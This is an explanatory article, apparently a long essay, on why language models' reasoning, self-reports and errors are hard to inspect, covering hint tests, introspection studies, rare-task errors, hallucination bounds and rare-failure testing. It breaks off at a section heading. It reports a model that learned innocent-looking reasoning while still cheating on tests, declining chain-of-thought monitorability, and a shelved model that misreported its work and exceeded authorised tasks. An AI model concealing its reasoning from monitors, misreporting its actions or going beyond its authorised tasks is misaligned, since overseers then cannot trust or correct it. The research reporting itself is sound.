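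When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the one. That method is correct, but the graph showed a different one. The model probably learned to add and to explain addition from different examples. Any computation that predicted the right total lowered the loss on printed sums, while the explanations in its training data came from people, who carry the one. So when asked for an explanation, the model produces what a person would have written.

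The model wrote this explanation after the answer. Many newer models write out a chain of thought first, so each new token can depend on the reasoning already written. If Claude had written out the carrying before answering, it might have used that step to get the answer. A chain of thought therefore deserves more trust than an explanation made up afterwards, but how much more is an empirical question.

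### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The usual test is to put something in the prompt that should not affect the answer and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer was always in the same position. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their answers but never mentioned the position.

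Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more direct version in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. A model answered each question with and without a hint that gave away an answer. If it answered B without the hint and C with a hint pointing to C, the hint had probably changed the answer. The measure is then

acknowledgement rate = cases where the reasoning mentions using the hint / cases where the hint changed the answer

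Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a separate 2025 test with different prompts, DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in reasoning. Such training seems to help, but the rate for the same model also varies between experiments.

*Lie to Me* (2026) repeats the test on newer reasoning models and looks separately at the chain of thought and the answer that follows it. In three of the models, the hint appeared in nearly all the reasoning and almost none of the answers:

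| Model | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint | Answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

Anyone who saw only the answers would almost always have missed the hint's influence. The measured rate of faithfulness also depends on the scoring. Over the whole study, one automatic judge classified 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, and another classified 82.6% as faithful. Deciding whether a passing remark about the user's opinion counts as admitting its influence is partly subjective.

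Barez and colleagues argue more generally that a chain of thought explains an answer only if its steps affect the answer, it includes every important cause, and its reasoning is sound. Models can fail these conditions in several ways. A model may calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next line without comment, so part of the work must have happened outside the text. In another experiment, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the reasoning about a square root did not change the answer. Barez and colleagues suggest that such mismatches are hard to avoid because a transformer computes many things in parallel, while the text can give only one account.

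Some of this evidence can be interpreted in other ways. A model that still gets the right answer after someone deletes a step may have redone that step without writing it down, and it might have used the written version if it had been there. Editing the text can also produce reasoning the model would never have written, and its response to that may not be typical. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness. A high acknowledgement rate also doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning had any effect, although a low rate does show that the reasoning omits something important.

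Many researchers still rely on this text. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought, and 21.7% had a method or safety argument that would fail if the text did not reflect the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Reading the reasoning anyway

A chain of thought can be useful without being a full explanation. Suppose a company wants to know whether a coding agent is cheating on its tests. A monitor, usually a second model, reads the agent's reasoning. One line in which the agent plans to cheat is enough, even if the text leaves out how the agent parses Python. OpenAI researchers found such lines during real training runs in 2025.

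The case for monitoring a model's written reasoning is strongest for hard problems. A model can add 36 and 59 without writing anything, but it may be unable to carry out a long calculation or a complicated plan unless it writes down the intermediate results. The text is then part of the computation, so a monitor can read steps the model needs to reach its answer. Barez and colleagues accept this for some tasks and ask researchers to check it task by task. They also point out that models sometimes do better when they write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering, so an improvement from extra text doesn't prove that the content of the text caused it.

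Training can also make the text useless. When the OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked innocent to the monitor, it learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept cheating. A 2025 paper co-written by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's model card described a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can tell what the model is doing from its reasoning. Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, for most output lengths.

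OpenAI added that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but that this finding came largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. It had seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own tests, but the decline is easy to believe because OpenAI had little to gain by publishing a bad result about its new product.

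Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before the model writes a word. Some outside experts worried mainly that competitors would copy the technique and extend it until little of the reasoning was in the text. Not all of them thought it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

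### Testing for introspection

A model could describe itself accurately without drawing on any inside information. For example, it can say it is a transformer because that description appeared in its training data. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore proposes counting a process as introspection only if it reveals the model's internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

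Felix Binder and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in 2024. They fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model predicted itself better. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that the first model had access to something the second lacked. But it may have worked out what it would answer and reported a property of the result, as a person can predict their answer to a sum by doing the sum. It could do this without being able to observe how it reached the answer.

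Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the model's internal state and asked about the change. To get a pattern for a concept such as bread, he recorded Claude's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for many other words. He then added the pattern while the model read a different prompt:

new activations = original activations + strength × concept pattern

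In this prompt, the researcher told the model that he might insert "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. He used the same text whether or not he had inserted anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before writing the word for the concept, and named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, none of the released Claude models reported a thought. In one odd failure, the model denied detecting anything when "ocean" was inserted, but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

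Lindsey tested several simpler explanations. Inserting the patterns during unrelated questions did not make the model wrongly answer yes more often, which suggests that they don't simply make it say yes. The model also still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so that it could talk about bread without claiming to detect it. Random patterns were detected less often, in 9 of 100 trials, even at much greater strength, so the size of the disturbance didn't explain everything.

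Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on models that anyone can inspect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, inserted 821 concepts into two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen reported an inserted thought in 53.9% of the trials with a coherent reply, and Llama in 31.7%. Neither reported one when nothing was inserted, in 30 and 50 trials respectively. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple", whatever the real concept was.

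The researchers think the models detect that something is wrong and then guess what it is. Even when the guess is right, the model may not have recognised the concept, because the inserted pattern also makes it more likely to write the word. Qwen named the concept much less often when the researchers stopped inserting the pattern before its reply began.

A bias toward answering yes was also harder to rule out in Qwen than in Claude. At one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported inserted thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some real detection remains at that setting. At many other layers, it was just as likely to report inserted thoughts in a different model as in itself.

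A model could detect a disturbance without observing its own activations. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as inserted thoughts too. When the models were given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Both may be responding to anything unusual, much as a simple program could print a warning whenever some number gets too large.

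In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept at one of ten marked words, or nowhere, and asked the model which. Three small models from different companies were right in 44 to 66% of the trials with an insertion, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. When the researchers inserted random patterns of the same size instead, the score fell below chance. The models had to locate the insertion, so a general sense that something was odd couldn't have produced these results. But the study tested only concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, and the results depended on trivial details. When the researchers shuffled the digits that labelled the words, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly reported an insertion in 87% of the trials that had none.

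Post-training strongly affects what a model reports about itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that the pretrained version of Google's Gemma 3 27B reported an inserted thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. After post-training, the false reports disappeared and some true ones remained. The researchers then removed the direction in the activations that drives refusals. At one strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0 to 7.3%. The model had apparently learned to deny having thoughts, which hid a signal that was there. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly found signs of an insertion in the probabilities of models whose written answers denied it.

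None of these models had to report something it had learned from its training data. Lederman and Mahowald mention a 2025 experiment that came closer. In it, models fine-tuned to make risky choices could describe themselves as risk-seeking when asked. The experimenters had chosen the trait, so they knew what to ask about and which answer was right. Someone who asks a model trained on the web the same question has to check its answer against its behavior.

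## Why do errors appear where nobody expects them?

Nobody can check every answer a model gives, so people tend to check the ones that look difficult. This works with a colleague, because someone who can do a hard sum can nearly always do an easier one. But a model's errors also depend on how often a task, a fact or a phrase appeared in its training data, and something easy for a person can still be rare on the web.

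### Codes that GPT-4 could and couldn't break

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so with a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Anyone who can decode a shift of 3 by counting back three letters can also decode a shift of 2. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same was true of GPT-4. They encoded 100 ordinary sentences with each of the 25 possible shifts, told the model which shift they had used and showed it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded about half with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with any of the remaining shifts.

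The three shifts that GPT-4 could handle are the three most common in C4, the filtered web collection that Dodge and colleagues audited. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on web forums use 13 to hide spoilers. However, 13 was the hardest of the three for GPT-4, even though it is by far the most common in C4. The researchers didn't have GPT-4's training data, so they could only suggest that its mixture of forums and textbooks differs from C4's.

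They found similar gaps in other pairs of tasks:

| Task | GPT-4's accuracy | Variant | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Put a sentence into Pig Latin, with "-ay" endings | 39% | The same with "-uv" endings | 13% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
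| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% | Sort them in descending order | 80% |

The formula in the second row, multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last two rows are the most informative. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions the two ways of sorting numbers about equally often. If sorting backwards were simply harder for GPT-4, it should have done worse at sorting numbers backwards too.

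Accuracy also depended on the answer. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences but only 13% of those that were jumbles, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The decoding steps are identical, and each message has only one right answer, so it shouldn't matter how likely the sentence is. In the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), the researchers explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

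p(answer | message) is proportional to p(message | answer) × p(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. An imperfect decoder gives some probability to wrong answers that are close to the right one. Suppose the message decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" and the first factor is 0.9 for "owl" and 0.1 for "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as likely to end that sentence, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 100, and the model will write "own" more than 99% of the time.

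My numbers here are invented, but GPT-4 did write "own" for that message.

When the researchers changed one word in each of many ordinary sentences in this way, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one. When a message used a shift cipher that GPT-4 could hardly decode, the model had almost nothing to go on and produced the most likely text instead. For example, it decoded a message about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

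The journal version added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and the probability of the answer affected performance for nearly every model and task. Claude 3 could decode some of the rare shifts, so it had probably learned a more general method, though it also did especially well with a shift of 13. McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks and unlikely answers are harder for these models. They mostly asked for the answer directly, and they expect better prompts to raise the scores.

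### What changed with reasoning models

The effect persisted in the preview version of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of the same tests on this version. The model did far better than earlier ones, but its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

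The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared with o1, which scored 100% when joining first letters and 99.9% when joining second letters. However, it used far more tokens on the second letters, and a gap in accuracy returned when the researchers made some tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. So even when a model scores near 100% on two tasks, there can be a difference between them that matters on harder problems.

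For models from 2025 and 2026, the evidence comes from related tests rather than the same ciphers:

- *CipherBank* (2025) found that every model it tested made many mistakes with names in two of its ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so this fits the earlier results, though the paper itself blames weak symbolic reasoning.
- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models copied sequences less accurately when the tokens were rare, although copying requires no knowledge of what they mean.
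- *FreqBLiMP* (2026) asked models to judge grammar with common and rare words. On one kind of passive sentence, average accuracy fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest. Other constructions hardly changed, so rare words don't cause a uniform loss of grammar.
- *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added keyboard slips to questions for GPT-5.4. Its accuracy fell by about 9 points on average in standard mode and 14.7 in thinking mode. Each task had only 100 questions, and some slips may have made a question unclear to anyone.
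- *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a frontier model that could count a row of letters up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 with section signs. Across 77 models that can reason or answer directly, the median gain from reasoning was zero.

Together, these results make it likely that newer models still depend on familiar wording and formats, but don't show how large McCoy's original effects would be today.

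As models get larger, their errors do seem to shift toward rarer tasks. In training experiments, *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) found that models learned tasks in order of frequency and that larger models learned rare ones much better. Models also learned a task less well when the same number of examples came in widely separated bursts, probably because they forgot some of it in between.

A model may also favour some answers before it has any evidence. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small open models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, but each model consistently preferred certain ones. The experiment reveals a preference only because the researchers know the letters contain no clue, which is rarely true of a real question.

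McCoy and colleagues suggest an easy remedy for errors with ciphers, which is to let the model run a short program. This doesn't work for a stranger's date of birth, because no program can calculate it.

### Facts that appear once

Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took questions from collections such as TriviaQA and counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that the documents caused the improvement. Larger models were more accurate on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents.

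The count is only a rough guide, because a document can mention two things without stating how they are related. The reversal curse complicates this further, since a model may reproduce a fact in only one direction.

These results explain why a model lacks rare facts, but not why it answers anyway. When Adam Kalai, a computer scientist, asked three popular models for the title of his dissertation, none gave the right title or year. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain conditions a pretrained model has to make errors of this kind, and Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions. It concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Birthdays are the standard example, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

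1. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them are the only statement about that person. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%.
2. Remove one statement at random. There is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't mention that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is in much the same position as the one removed, so about 20% of new statements will be about people whose birthdays are not in the data.
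3. If a model has to give a date for those people, it can only guess, and it will be right about once in 365 times. It will therefore be wrong on about 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of all the questions, even if it remembers every birthday it has seen.

The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it has no information. This is where calibration comes in. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, and text that mentions a person's birthday usually gives the date. A model that matches those frequencies will therefore usually give a date too. In simplified form, the result is

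error rate ≥ singleton rate − calibration gap − small corrections

The calibration gap measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. The corrections shrink as the dataset and the number of possible wrong answers grow. They are large for a yes-or-no question, because a guess is right half the time.

The 20% is an illustration, and applying the result to a real model requires several assumptions. The questions must come up as often as the corresponding statements do in the training data. If users mostly ask about famous people, the model will make fewer errors. The statements must also be independent of one another, which web pages are not. When fifty sites copy one page, a fact that somebody wrote down once no longer counts as a singleton, so the singleton rate will underestimate how much is missing. The proof also assumes that the training data contain no errors,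 and the errors in real data would probably cause the model to make more.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in experiments and found that its size varied considerably with the model and the data. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why errors about rare facts are so persistent than for calculating a particular chatbot's error rate.

Post-training can teach a chatbot to say "I don't know" more often than its training text did, instead of inventing a birthday. The lower limit then no longer forces it to make errors. But many benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. If the benchmark deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average.

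A search tool helps by putting the missing fact in the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving models relevant documents made them less dependent on what they had seen in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models with search. If the search finds nothing useful, the model still has to guess or abstain.

### How people predict a model's mistakes

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared people's sense of difficulty with models' errors. It covered several families of models as developers made them larger and gave them more post-training. The models did better on questions that people found easy, so human difficulty is a reasonable first guess at where models will err. But even the larger models made errors on easy questions, and users could not safely stop checking answers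 at any level of difficulty.

The newer models also avoided fewer questions. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, told Science Media Centre Spain that they tended to give plausible wrong answers instead. This can make a model less dependable even as its score improves. Suppose an old model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer the other 40. A new one answers all 100 and gets 75 right. The new model scores higher, but 25% of its answers are wrong, compared with 17% of the old model's.

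Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These examples show that the problem still existed in late 2024, but not how common it was, because the researchers hand-picked them.

Some tasks that are easy for people are still very hard for recent models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 visual problems, such as counting the regions in a drawing or the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved nine of the problems and Claude Fable 5 solved three, although Fable 5 does very well on tests of reasoning and coding. The exam has only five problems of each kind and concentrates on a particular weakness, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would meet such a gap. But it does show that a model's programming ability can be a very poor guide to how well it handles visual problems.

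After seeing a model get a question right or wrong, people change what they expect of it on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of these changes, using questions from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks. People's expectations were consistent enough for a program to predict them, but they often didn't match what the models could do. Where mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

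A stronger model can do worse than a weaker one when people trust it with more questions. Suppose people have 100 questions. They have seen a weak model fail often, so they give it only the 20 it seems to handle well, and it gets 19 right. They have seen a strong model answer difficult questions, so they give it all 100, and it gets 85 right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the strong model scores 70 and the weak one 18. If a wrong answer loses ten points, the weak model still scores 9, but the strong one scores −65.

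The strong model is better at the questions, but people don't know which 15 to withhold from it. Both the *Nature* paper and this one measured models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may have fewer odd gaps. But if newer models err less often, users will have fewer chances to learn where the remaining errors are.

### Tokens that were missing from training

Some errors come from details of the training process that users never see. Before training a language model, developers use a program to build a vocabulary of tokens from a sample of text. The program repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces of text into longer ones, so a username that appears often enough in the sample can become a single token. If the developers then train the model on different text, in which that username hardly ever appears, the model has a token for the username but learns almost nothing about how to use it.

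The best-known example of a token that rarely appeared in training is "SolidGoldMagikarp". Such tokens can look like ordinary words in a prompt, yet make a model produce garbled or invented text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find them automatically. In many models, training adjusts a token's embedding (its list of numbers at the model's input) only when the token appears in the text, apart from a routine step that shrinks all the weights a little. An embedding that has stayed very small therefore suggests that the token rarely appeared in the training text.

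Land and Bartolo picked the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each model and prompted the model to repeat them. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of even 1%. These tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The results also support the explanation, because several models share a vocabulary but trained on different data:

| Model | Where its vocabulary came from | Under-trained tokens, out of about 1,000 suspects |
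|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | made for GPT-2 | 49 |
| GPT-J 6B | borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | made from the Pile, on which the model also trained | 10 |
| OLMo 7B (v1.7) | borrowed from GPT-NeoX | 178 |

The models with borrowed vocabularies had far more under-trained tokens. OLMo's training data are public, so Land and Bartolo could also count how often each token appeared in them, and the embeddings predicted those counts well.

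The cause leaves a simple trace in the weights, so developers can list these errors before any user runs into them. Nobody has an equally simple way to find rare facts or unfamiliar tasks, because they don't each have their own list of numbers to inspect.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP, the model that learned to match images with captions, makes a different kind of mistake: it sometimes classifies an object as the word written on it. CLIP classifies a picture by picking the best match from several possible captions. When OpenAI researchers put a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and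 "meerkat" 0.2%.

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$", so dollar signs on a photograph of a dog can make CLIP label it a piggy bank. CLIP probably learned this in training because web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as a brand name or the title on a book cover, and a model that can read those words will match more captions correctly. Reading would help an ordinary ImageNet classifier much less.

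The choice of captions may partly explain the error. If the only choices are "apple" and "iPod", both describe something in the picture. Others soon found that better-worded captions greatly reduced these mistakes, which suggests that CLIP could distinguish an apple with a note on it from an actual iPod, but the usual captions didn't describe that difference. Still, someone who used CLIP to sort photographs would have had little reason to test it on labelled fruit, since no person would make that mistake.

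### Why the errors are hard to see

The apple's owner can look at the picture and see that CLIP is wrong, but a reader can't tell that a birthday is wrong just by looking at it. A language model was trained on so many dates that it can write a convincing one for anybody, whether or not that person's birthday was in its training data. A person who was guessing might hesitate or word the answer clumsily, but a model produces guesses and remembered facts by the same process and with the same fluency. Its probabilities may indicate that the date is unreliable, but most users see only the words.

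Wout Schellaert, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, says in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that having users supervise models won't solve the problem, because people trust them too much and miss wrong answers at every level of difficulty. A model's tendency to produce likely text can make errors even harder to notice, because it replaces a surprising truth with something more natural. In one of McCoy's coded messages, some people's names "were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded the verb as "changed", and an editor who saw only the two English sentences would probably have thought "changed" was correct.

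## How much testing would find the rare errors?

Since users miss errors that look right, developers try to find them by testing before release. Medicine has a simple rule for estimating how common a problem could be when tests haven't found it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 article, warns surgeons not to assume a technique is safe just because it hasn't harmed anyone yet, and recommends the "rule of three", which the Canadian statistician Hanley published in 1983. If n patients have had an operation and none had a certain complication, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is about 3/n.

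The same rule applies to a model that fails on each query with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

With any higher failure rate, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion queries |
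|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A developer would need three billion tests to show in this way that a model will fail no more than about once in a billion queries. That is more queries than the model would receive in the period of use the tests are meant to predict.

The bound is an upper limit, and treating it as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an old model fails on 0.02% of queries and a new one has passed all 10,000 of its tests. The new model's bound is 0.03%, so a manager who compares the two figures will keep the old one. But a model that fails 0.02% of the time has only a 14% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so the evidence favours the new model. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that deliberately conservative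 bounds can lead to this kind of mistake. They prefer estimates that start from what people already know about the risk.

### Common faults and rare ones

Three hundred tests have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that appears in 1% of tasks, so ordinary testing works well for common faults. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of results from OpenAI's own tests. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used external tools when this was unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, so OpenAI had to weigh the model's persistence against its obedience.

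OpenAI's testing found the faults before the public had the model, but the press reports give no failure rates. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how rare a fault these tests would have caught.

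### When the bound doesn't hold

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent and drawn from the same mix of queries as real use. Ten thousand light rewordings of 100 questions may reveal little more than the 100 questions would, and the bound for 100 tests is 3%. A mismatch with real use is worse, because adding tests from the same set lowers the bound without revealing the errors the set misses. Suppose the test set leaves out a kind of query that makes up 1% of use, and the model fails on a tenth of those queries. The model will then fail on at least 0.1% of all queries, more than three times the 0.03% bound from 10,000 tests.

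Somebody also has to notice the failures. If graders miss some of them, the rule becomes

upper bound ≈ 3 / (number of tests passed × share of failures that graders catch)

If graders catch only one failure in ten, an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate rises to 0.3%. Multiple-choice answers take almost no work to check because a program can mark them, but a summary of a patient's records can be wrong in many ways, and only someone who has read the records will notice. At ten minutes per answer, checking 10,000 answers takes about 1,700 hours. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires 3 million answers, which would take about 250 years of full-time work to check.

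Developers use other models to judge the answers, but these judges also make mistakes. If one answer in 100,000 is a failure and the judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure, and people then have to check those alarms.

### Finding the weak categories

Testers can do much better than random sampling if they know where failures are concentrated. Suppose all of a model's failures involve a topic that makes up 0.1% of use. Three hundred queries on that topic would find about as many failures as 300,000 random ones.

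*Domino* (2022) describes a method meant to find such groups automatically. The method represents each input as a list of numbers, using a model like CLIP that places images and matching text close together. It then groups similar inputs on which the tested model makes similar errors, and searches for words that lie close to each group. Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 photographs wrong, and 200 of those errors are among 250 photographs taken at night. Its error rate is 5% overall but 80% at night, and the developer could use a label such as "dark street" to decide which photographs to collect next.

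The method needs only the model's outputs, but somebody must already know the right answers, and the failures must be in the test results. It also needs improvement for groups where the model does only slightly worse than elsewhere. *Domino* left open whether people could act on the descriptions. When Nari Johnson and colleagues tested two such programs with a small number of users in 2023, the groups were somewhat more useful than a simple baseline, but people had trouble forming hypotheses from them.

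### The same request, ten thousand times

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a request that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. Most safety tests take only one or a few answers to each request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 10,000. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training, and another model judged the answers:

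| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks its most likely token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, whatever the request, would produce a figure of about 63% even if every answer were harmless. The low result for Olmo 3 suggests that the judge rarely makes this mistake with plain refusals, but such mistakes could still have inflated the other figures.

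Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a method called importance sampling. They made an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, by adding a direction to its activations. They then sampled answers from the copy and corrected for the alteration:

estimated risk = average of [1 if the answer is harmful, otherwise 0] × p(original model writes it) / p(altered model writes it)

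Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each harmful answer was 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.001, and the original model's estimated risk of giving one is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. A thousand samples from the original model would probably have contained no harmful answers.

The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method worked for harmful requests, and for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions. However, the comparison can't check estimates much below one in 10,000, and some are as low as five in a trillion. The estimates will also tend to be too low if the original model can fail in a way that the altered copy rarely does. The method needs the model's weights, and the experiments covered only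 single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the tested model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Chance may have raised the 19% figure somewhat, since it is the highest of 25 estimates. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. So even thousands of safe answers to one wording are weak evidence that another wording is safe.

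### Forecasting from the worst cases seen so far

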